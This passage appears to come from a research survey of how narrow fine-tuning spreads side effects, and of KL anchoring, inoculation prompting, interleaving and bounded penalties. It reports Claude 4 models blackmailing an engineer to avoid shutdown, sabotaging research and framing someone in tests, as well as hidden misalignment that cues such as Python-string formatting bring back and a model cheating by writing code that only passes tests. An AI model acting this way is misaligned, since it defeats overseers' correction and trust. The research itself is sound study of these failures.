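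*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents, but applies the penalty when the agent chooses an action, without changing its parameters. Several smaller models score each possible action and a cautious default action. The penalty for an action is the sum, across these models, of the absolute difference between its score and the default's. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, much like a Lagrange multiplier.

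They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a text adventure game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The looser target cut violations by about two-fifths with no clear loss of reward, while the strictest lost most of the agent's gain over always choosing the default action. But the smaller models scored named concerns such as honesty and fairness, and the method used a list of ethical violations to pick the default action and adjust the penalty. It therefore depends much more on people naming what matters than AUP with random goals does.

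Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned small models to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, without using an impact penalty. They labeled each tool by whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, and trained the models on examples that asked for confirmation before the irreversible actions. The models learned to ask when using the tools from training, but did so much less often with new tools. Adding the labels to the new tools' descriptions helped only a little, and further training against bad actions worked no better than more training on good examples.

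## Side effects that targeted constraints leave uncorrected

Like Kovalenko and Redchych's confirmation training, other targeted constraints may not hold on prompts they don't cover. They can also miss a side effect because nobody listed the behavior, or because it appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. Such cues are especially hard to find because the model answers the same question normally when the cue is absent.

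### Behavior that nobody listed

A reward for something else gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. The increases didn't look especially alarming, and the habit continued.

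ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious with GPT-5.4. At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor outputs with those words.

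Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI suggests that the habit also reinforced itself, because rewarded responses contained goblins, some of the model's responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and those examples made the next model more likely to mention goblins. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

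OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

Once someone had noticed the goblins, a rule limiting mentions of them would have been easy to write. A complete list would also have had to include pigeons but leave out frogs, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. KL anchoring might not have helped much either. If a model mentions goblins in one response in 1,000, a 175% rise in that rate can increase the KL divergence by as little as 0.001 nats. If the reference model already has the habit, anchoring to that model preserves it.

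Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to search for. A tendency to make medical advice slightly too optimistic could spread in the same way, but there would be no particular word to search for.

Developers also can't rely on experts to tell them which side effects to list. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

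### Prompts that the constraint doesn't cover

A developer sometimes monitors the right behavior on too few kinds of prompts. Mushtaq and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two small models to stop refusing requests in a single area, either cybersecurity or safety. The models also refused less often in other areas, such as bias. Further training on a small set of examples from the affected areas restored most of the refusals there, but a developer would first have to identify those areas.

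Anthropic found a similar gap in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the narrow coverage of the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat conversations without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents that read email and take actions.

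The researchers first tried training on the problem directly. They generated thousands of scenarios built like the test, kept the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

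| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets did equally well on these tests. In a separate automated audit, however, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Training that included the test-like scenarios brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

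Although this experiment tried to repair an existing fault rather than prevent a side effect of fine-tuning, its lesson applies directly to targeted constraints. A developer who trains on a measurement can drive it to 1% and learn little about the behavior it was supposed to represent. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Smith and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale when balancing gender in eight professions made two others less balanced.

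Training evidently carried over for reasons other than resemblance to the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. Variety also helped, as test results improved faster when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations, even though the model never needed the tools.

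### Why a narrow edit spreads

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under some conditions a narrow edit must change a model's outputs elsewhere. They call this change spillover. Their proof covers fine-tuning by gradient descent on a few examples, with the squared difference between output and target as the loss. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model's outputs on the new examples miss their targets by a total distance *r*.
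2. Moving the parameters by one unit changes those outputs by at most some amount σ. To close the gap, training has to move the parameters by roughly *r*/σ or more.
3. Gradient descent builds every update out of the gradients of the training examples. If the updates are small, nearly all the movement stays in the few directions that these gradients span at the start.
4. Take any other set of inputs, and measure how much the outputs on them typically change per unit of movement in each of those directions. Let γ be the smallest of these values. Awasthi and colleagues call it the tangent-space overlap.
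5. The parameters have moved by at least about *r*/σ, and each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ. The change elsewhere is therefore at least about γ*r*/σ.

In symbols,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(f_{\mathrm{new}}(x) - f_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\big)^2\Big] \;\ge\; C \left(\frac{\gamma\, r}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where *f* is the model's output, the average is over the other inputs, and *C* is a fixed constant. Spillover can be zero only if γ is zero, which means that some direction used in training has no effect on the other inputs.

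A model with two parameters shows why small updates don't solve the problem. Let its output on an input (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) be *θ*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *θ*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and suppose the developer wants to raise the output on the input (1, 1) by 1. Two of the many possible solutions are:

| Change in (*θ*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*<sub>2</sub>) | Size of the change | Effect on (1, 1) | Effect on (1, 0) | Effect on (1, −1) |
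|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Gradient descent finds the solution in the top row, which changes the parameters as little as possible. A penalty on parameter movement would favor this solution too, even though it changes the output on (1, 0). A developer who holds the output on (1, 0) fixed gets the bottom row instead. That solution moves the parameters further and changes the output on (1, −1), which plain training left unchanged. A large model has far more freedom to satisfy many such conditions at once, but its outputs on inputs outside the protected set can still change.

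Awasthi and colleagues checked the theory on linear models and on small networks with one attention layer. They trained each model on data from two populations, changed the labels of a few examples from one population, and fine-tuned the model on those examples. They then measured spillover, which is how much the outputs changed on the other population. Spillover grew with the number of directions the two populations had in common. It also increased when the researchers spread out the second population so that its inputs lay further from the training examples. A penalty that pulled the parameters back toward their original values greatly reduced how far they moved, but spillover remained large when the populations shared many directions.

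*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) also found that parameter drift is an unreliable sign of lost abilities, since models with similar drift can lose very different amounts of ability. Under fixed training conditions, progress on the task and damage to broader abilities followed a common curve, and many methods meant to stabilize training mostly changed how fast the model moved along it. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that KL penalties made training stop earlier on the same curve of reward against KL.

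The spillover bound falls well short of proving that emergent misalignment is unavoidable. It weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ is a minimum over all the directions in use and each example can add more directions. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples. The bound also assumes squared error, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy, and it counts every change as spillover, including improvements. Finally, it covers only training on the new examples alone. A KL penalty on other prompts adds their gradients to the updates and so changes the directions, so the theorem doesn't rule out that output anchoring could work. Where its conditions hold, the theorem does rule out preventing spillover just by making the update gentle enough.

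### Cues that bring the behavior back

Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment after three common remedies: mixing good data into the bad, training on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting. They also retested the dataset that had seemed harmless in the original experiments, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue | Cue |
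|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths good conversation, one-fifth insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a Python string |
| Four-fifths safe recipes, one-fifth poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions | Fishing, seafood or the sea |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code at the user's request | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% | Material for a class |
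| Inoculation during training on wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 21.6% | The inoculation prompt |

Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data mostly hid the misalignment. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. With the Python cue, the rate was 25.0%, not much higher than the 22.3% measured when 20% of the data was insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5%.

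The fish-recipe experiment used good and bad data of the same kind. Every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and no other recipe did. After fine-tuning on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, so it had learned more than a rule about recipes. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which models trained only on insecure code do much worse.

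Training on good data afterward came closest to working. With the cue, the misalignment rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the cue but far below the cued rates after mixing. Two of the eight questions accounted for most of the remaining misalignment. The result may be less reassuring for agents. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

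The legitimate requests for insecure code had a clear effect only on GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue.

#### Unexpected cues after inoculation

With inoculation, it's hard to guess which prompts will bring the trait back. In one test, the training data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers, all in a distinctive format, that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time when they had no system prompt.

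With the inoculation prompt, however, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than if the developer had done nothing. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back in some models, at rates from 0% to 90% across training runs. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had this effect. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very similar to it restored the persona.

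Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers instead of 21.6%, and milder cues produced none. After training on another model's answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 18.4% misaligned answers when cued. When that model reasoned before answering, the rate was 6.3% if the training data left out the reasoning and 3.1% if the data included it. The benefit of self-written answers was less reliable and was largely absent in Qwen3-32B.

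Later attempts to remove the cue have had partial success. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the prompts for training on risky advice. Afterward, the researchers told the model that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode, without using the invented word. On questions similar to the training data, these cues raised the misalignment rate from 21% to between 38% and 51%. Before that training, the rate had been zero with or without the cues.

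*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label that users would find hard to imitate. The researchers tried 1,040 typed system prompts on one model, and none produced the same internal state as the label. On a programming task where the unwanted trait was writing code that only passes the tests, the method removed the trigger in two of three models. But descriptions of the cheating brought the cheating back in two of the models, and the method failed on two other tasks.

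#### Why good data leaves the cue in place

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad data by shifting its behavior in general or only on prompts with features of that data, such as code templates. Good conversations in the training mix discourage the general shift, because it would make the model do badly on them. They don't discourage misbehavior on coding prompts, because none of them resemble coding prompts.

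The researchers considered KL anchoring outside the scope of their study and didn't test it, so these rates aren't direct evidence about it. But the same reasoning suggests that the choice of anchor prompts would matter. A KL penalty on ordinary chat leaves the model's behavior on coding prompts unconstrained, much as mixing in chat data does. A penalty on the fine-tuning data does cover prompts with the cue, but it also works against whatever the developer wants the model to learn.

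Someone who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess the right cue. A developer who has the data can at least rewrite the standard questions in the data's formats and settings. This would have caught the Python and fishing cues, though probably not an instruction to avoid unexpected characters.

### Doubts about emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence for hidden side effects comes from emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first round produced emergent misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

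The safe answers in this experiment were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths and repeated the experiment, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and it no longer looked lasting, because a model that had recovered could become misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and sudden changes in the added LoRA weights, which an earlier study had reported as an internal sign of misalignment.

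These results weaken the suggestion in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a small amount of good data is a dependable repair. They also weaken the claim that a jump in the weights reliably reveals misalignment during training. More generally, comparisons between good and bad datasets need to control for length and other superficial differences.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment (EM), and they write that their findings do "not imply that EM is absent". They used one model and mainly one dataset. Their criticism doesn't apply to the goblin example, and it has little bearing on the comparisons with and without a cue, because each comparison uses the same trained model and changes only the prompt.

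If anything, the finding about length makes targeted constraints harder to design. Few developers would think to match the length of their good and bad examples, yet a difference in length was enough to change whether a repair seemed to last. The study also found no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests. The model could therefore have satisfied a constraint on refusals while giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

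Soligo and colleagues built new datasets that produce emergent misalignment more consistently. They found that general misalignment fits the training data with lower loss than misalignment confined to the subject of the data, and that it is less affected by small disturbances. A model can learn the narrow version if training includes a KL penalty. The penalty keeps the misalignment from spreading to other subjects, but the model still learns the harmful behavior in the data.

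## When anchoring blocks the intended change

A KL anchor can limit side effects that nobody listed, but it most heavily penalizes behavior that the reference model almost never shows, even when the developer wants that behavior.

### Rare behaviors and the strength of the penalty

The earlier example of a behavior that the reference model shows once in 1,000 responses extends to other rates. If a wanted behavior earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the exponential tilt derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* turns a reference rate of *q* into an optimal rate of *p*, where

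$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{1/\beta}$$

| β | Reference rate 1 in 10 | Reference rate 1 in 1,000 | Reference rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 96% | 2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the behavior by about 22,000, but a one-in-a-million behavior reaches only 2%. The one-in-1,000 behavior reaches 50% at a β of about 0.14, and the one-in-a-million behavior does so at about 0.07. Measuring a rate of one in a million takes millions of samples, so developers seldom know *q* for a new behavior and usually have to find β by trial and error.

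GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so these exact numbers don't apply to it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO's success rate still converges to a level that depends on β and the reference model's success rate, and that this level is always above the reference model's rate.

Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model learns a rare behavior either. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, about 98% of groups of 16 responses will contain no correct answer to learn from.

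### Five defenses on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues compared five defenses against emergent misalignment and measured how much each interfered with the intended task. They had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune models through an online service. These companies want to prevent broad misalignment without making the service useless for unusual tasks.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad advice on law, medicine and security. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers to 24 general questions for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers also asked 30 questions on each dataset's subject to see whether the model had learned the narrow behavior.

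In this test, giving harmful advice on legal questions counts as successful learning because the harmful data stands in for any task that differs from what the model would normally do. A defense that prevents the model from learning the harmful data may also prevent it from learning a harmless but unusual task.

The KL penalty applied to the fine-tuning data, with β at 0.1. LDIFS, a form of feature-space regularization, penalized the squared distance between the new and original activations at every fifth layer. The other defenses were preventive steering with an "evil" persona vector, an inoculation prompt, and interleaving with 5% additional ordinary conversation. The results for legal advice were:

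| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| LDIFS | 26.8% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Preventive steering | 1.0% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.5% | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.3% | 21.2% | 20.0% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.8% | 21.7% | 15.0% |

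The KL penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% on all four datasets. It also cut the narrow behavior, by 31% for medical advice and by 50% to 62% for the other three. The table understates the loss on legal questions because the undefended model gave many incoherent answers, which can't count as misaligned. Among coherent legal answers, about a third were harmful without a defense and 9% with the KL penalty.

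LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1, which may mean the penalty was too weak throughout that range. The researchers didn't test strengths above 1, so a much stronger penalty might still work.

#### No single best β

They also varied the strength of the KL penalty. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for two of the datasets:

| β | Code data, general questions | Code data, coding questions | Legal data, general questions | Legal data, legal questions |
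|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.04% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

For insecure code, setting β to 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and barely reduced performance on the narrow task. The same setting left most of the misalignment from legal advice in place, and no setting tested for legal advice separated the two behaviors as well as 0.03 did for insecure code. KL anchoring is attractive because a developer doesn't have to name the side effect, but choosing β well evidently requires measuring it.

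Each of these figures comes from a single run. The legal results at β = 0.1 differ slightly from those in the main comparison, which roughly indicates the noise. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, showed the same pattern. On legal advice, the KL penalty cut its general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% and the narrow behavior from 31.3% to 7.7%.

#### Interleaving chosen by perplexity gap

Interleaving came closest to preventing the side effect while leaving the task alone, especially with carefully chosen examples. Kaczér and colleagues choose them by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

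1. Fine-tune several models on harmful datasets other than the one under test.
2. Take a large set of ordinary questions with good answers, and compute the average loss per token on each answer under the misaligned models and under the original aligned model.
3. Give each example the score

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\mathrm{mis}} - L_{\mathrm{aligned}}}{L_{\mathrm{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking.

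4. Discard answers that look like refusals, and mix the highest-scoring examples into the fine-tuning data.

A model that drifts toward misalignment gets much worse at predicting the high-scoring answers, so training on these answers counters the drift most strongly. The fourth step is necessary because many of the highest-ranked answers were refusals, and training on those refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

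With 5% added data, the selected examples reduced general misalignment by 94% on average, and the models still learned the narrow tasks almost completely. The advantage over random examples was less clear in the 32B model. With 5% added data, random examples did slightly better on legal and security advice, and selected examples did better on all four datasets only with larger amounts.

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good conversations hid misalignment that a cue could bring back, which is a reason for caution here. Kaczér and colleagues asked each general question in three formats but averaged the results, so a problem confined to one format could be hard to see.

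### Why some tasks survived the penalty

To test harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues made up arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. In one version "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so the correct answer to "4 + 2" is 8. They also trained models to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and used GRPO to train a smaller model on grade-school math. The table gives the share of correct answers, with β at 0.1:

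| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, normal meanings | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| "+" and "×" swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| "+" and "×" swapped, "−" and "÷" swapped | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| All four meanings rotated | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| Grade-school math (GRPO) | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The other four defenses did little or no harm on the arithmetic tasks. The KL penalty kept the model at zero, where it had started, on all three altered versions. It didn't hurt on Faroese, even though the model had started at zero there too.

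A likely reason is that a model can score zero on two tasks while giving their target answers very different probabilities. The reference model is almost certain that 4 + 2 is 6, so it gives "8" a tiny probability. The Faroese answers are phrases from the passage in the prompt, and a model that puts the right phrase in a longer sentence scores zero for exact match. Training may mostly have taught the model to give the phrase alone.

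A rough calculation shows how much the reference model's confidence could matter. Suppose the training data always continues with the same token, and training minimizes the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the reverse KL. The best compromise depends on the probability that the reference model gives that token:

| Reference probability | Best probability after training | Chance of ten such tokens in a row |
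|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 48% | 0.07% |

Solving an altered problem requires several tokens in a row that the reference model gives low probability. Forward KL would penalize the least likely of these tokens less, since the best compromise would give them 91% probability however confident the reference model was in a different token. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this explanation or compare forward and reverse KL.

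Grade-school math was easier to improve under the penalty. The model already solved 66.3% of the problems, and reaching 90.7% required only about 0.16 nats of KL divergence. Stronger penalties still blocked the improvement, partly at β = 0.3, where accuracy was 78.3%, and entirely at β = 1, where it fell to 61.3%, below the starting accuracy.

The math figures are averages over three runs, while the arithmetic and Faroese figures in the table come from single runs. Noise probably doesn't explain three near-zero scores where ordinary training reached at least 30%. The small gain on Faroese is less certain. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often a KL penalty would interfere with real customers' tasks.

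*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also found that the effect of a KL penalty depends on the task. It compared the penalty with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. With β at 0.3, a small model trained with the penalty solved 82.5% of one set of planning problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 79.7% with replay. The penalty also kept the planning solutions more varied, because the reference model's solutions were already varied. On another task, MathIR, the model solved 20.7% of problems with the penalty and 81.6% with replay.

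### Reasoning models without a KL term

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning can move them far from the original model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that drops the KL term because this movement is part of the intended change. The system raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO. However, *DAPO* attributes the improvement to five other changes and doesn't test the removal of KL separately.

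DAPO still clips each update, so training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 28% since the model generated the response. For example, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.28% before the next round of responses. Clipping slows the model's movement away from the original, but doesn't limit how far it can move over many rounds.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests this more directly. The Skywork team first trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with β at 0.001, then continued training with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the model moved back toward the reference, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero, and the AIME score improved little from then on. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a β of 0.0001 worked better than 0.001 and led to longer responses.

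*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that dropping the KL penalty saves the memory and computation needed for a reference model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists several successful projects that removed the penalty, but also two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and still improved substantially.

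Some of the damage blamed on the KL penalty may come from how developers compute it. Skywork, like GRPO, used a kind of estimator in the loss that has a different gradient from reverse KL. Shah and colleagues compared this setup with three whose gradients are correct on average, training a 7-billion-parameter model on math with β at 0.1. All three did better on both math and other tasks.

Other teams had trouble without a KL penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects were. Training easily collapsed with β at zero, but a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest that something about visual-spatial problems may cause the collapse.

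NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps β at 0.0001. It argues that removing the penalty suits base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, while a model that already reasons coherently benefits from staying near its starting point. Skywork's result doesn't quite fit this explanation, because its model had also learned to reason before the experiment, so the tenfold difference in β may matter more than the choice of starting model.

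These comparisons mostly measure scores on the trained task or training stability, so they provide little evidence about what else changes when a developer removes the penalty.

### Resetting the reference

A developer can keep the KL penalty but update the reference model. The NVIDIA team found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss during training, so the updates shrank. When scores dropped or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarted the optimizer. Scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the team extended the first training run, but training recovered after this kind of reset.

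Over eight runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 percentage points in math and 13.9 in coding. These gains can't all be attributed to the resets, because some resets coincided with new data, changes to the reward or more responses per problem. Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiment is better evidence that resets help.

Other researchers move the anchor for different reasons. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, and updates the anchor at regular intervals so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop reasoning too early. *ARMOR* (2026) anchors to the best model found so far.

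In the ideal case, each reset applies the exponential tilt again. With β at 0.5, a behavior that starts at 0.1% and earns a reward of 1 reaches 0.7% after the first stage, then 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% after the next four. Five stages at β = 0.5 therefore have the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.1. Using several stages lets the developer take smaller steps and test the model between them, but any bad habit that tends to earn reward grows in the same way.

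The KL curve can also mislead, because it drops to zero at each reset while the distance from the original model may keep growing. A developer can avoid this by keeping the original model and also measuring the divergence from it. Loosening an anchor partway through training is also risky. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo's group that emergent misalignment can spread after only a little training without the penalty.

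### Bounded penalties

Another option is to limit how much the penalty can charge for a new behavior. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, replace reverse KL with skew reverse KL, which compares the model with a mixture of itself and the reference:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha\,\pi(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Li and colleagues apply this skewed KL at each token, with *y* as the next token and α at 0.8. The mixture always gives a token at least 80% of the current model's probability for it, so the log ratio can't exceed ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If training makes a token 100 times as likely as before, the log ratio is 4.6 with ordinary KL and 0.22 with the skewed version. They prove that the gradient's resistance to raising a token's probability has the same cap, but its resistance to lowering one has no cap.

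They trained models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and also tested them on TruthfulQA. Calibration error measures the gap between how often a model gives the same answer and how often that answer is correct, so lower is better. The results with GRPO were:

| Model | KL term | MATH, solved in four tries | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
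| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Bounded | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bounded | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

Without a penalty, training on math made both models much less truthful. An ordinary KL penalty prevented nearly all of this loss, but also about half of the gain in math. The bounded version prevented most of the loss and kept most of the gain. Results with DAPO and a third algorithm were similar.

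A further experiment helps explain the damage. Using no penalty, Li and colleagues trained the 3B model on only its correct answers, then on only its incorrect ones. TruthfulQA accuracy fell to 37.9% with the correct answers and to 31% with the incorrect ones. They point out that the algorithm lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including the parts that were accurate and well written. With correct answers, it reinforces any faulty steps that happened to lead to the right result.

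The drop in truthfulness seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, in which reinforcement learning without a KL penalty barely affected old abilities. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different tests and training settings, and a model that moves further from its starting point should forget more.

Both penalties used β = 0.04, so it isn't clear that the bounded, skewed version would beat ordinary KL with a smaller β. The bound also weakens the guarantee that a KL budget provides. If a behavior's probability rises from one in a million to 1, ordinary reverse KL is at least 13.8 nats, but the skewed version can be as low as 0.22. The tests covered factual questions and calibration but not emergent misalignment.

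### An online refiner

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, let the reference model correct the new model's answers instead of holding it to the old ones:

1. The model in training answers a question and receives a reward.
2. The reference model sees the question and the answer, with instructions to copy a correct answer exactly and make minimal changes to a faulty one. For programming problems, it also sees the reward.
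3. The algorithm discards the revised answer unless it earns a higher reward than the original.
4. Training makes the remaining revised answers more likely, alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

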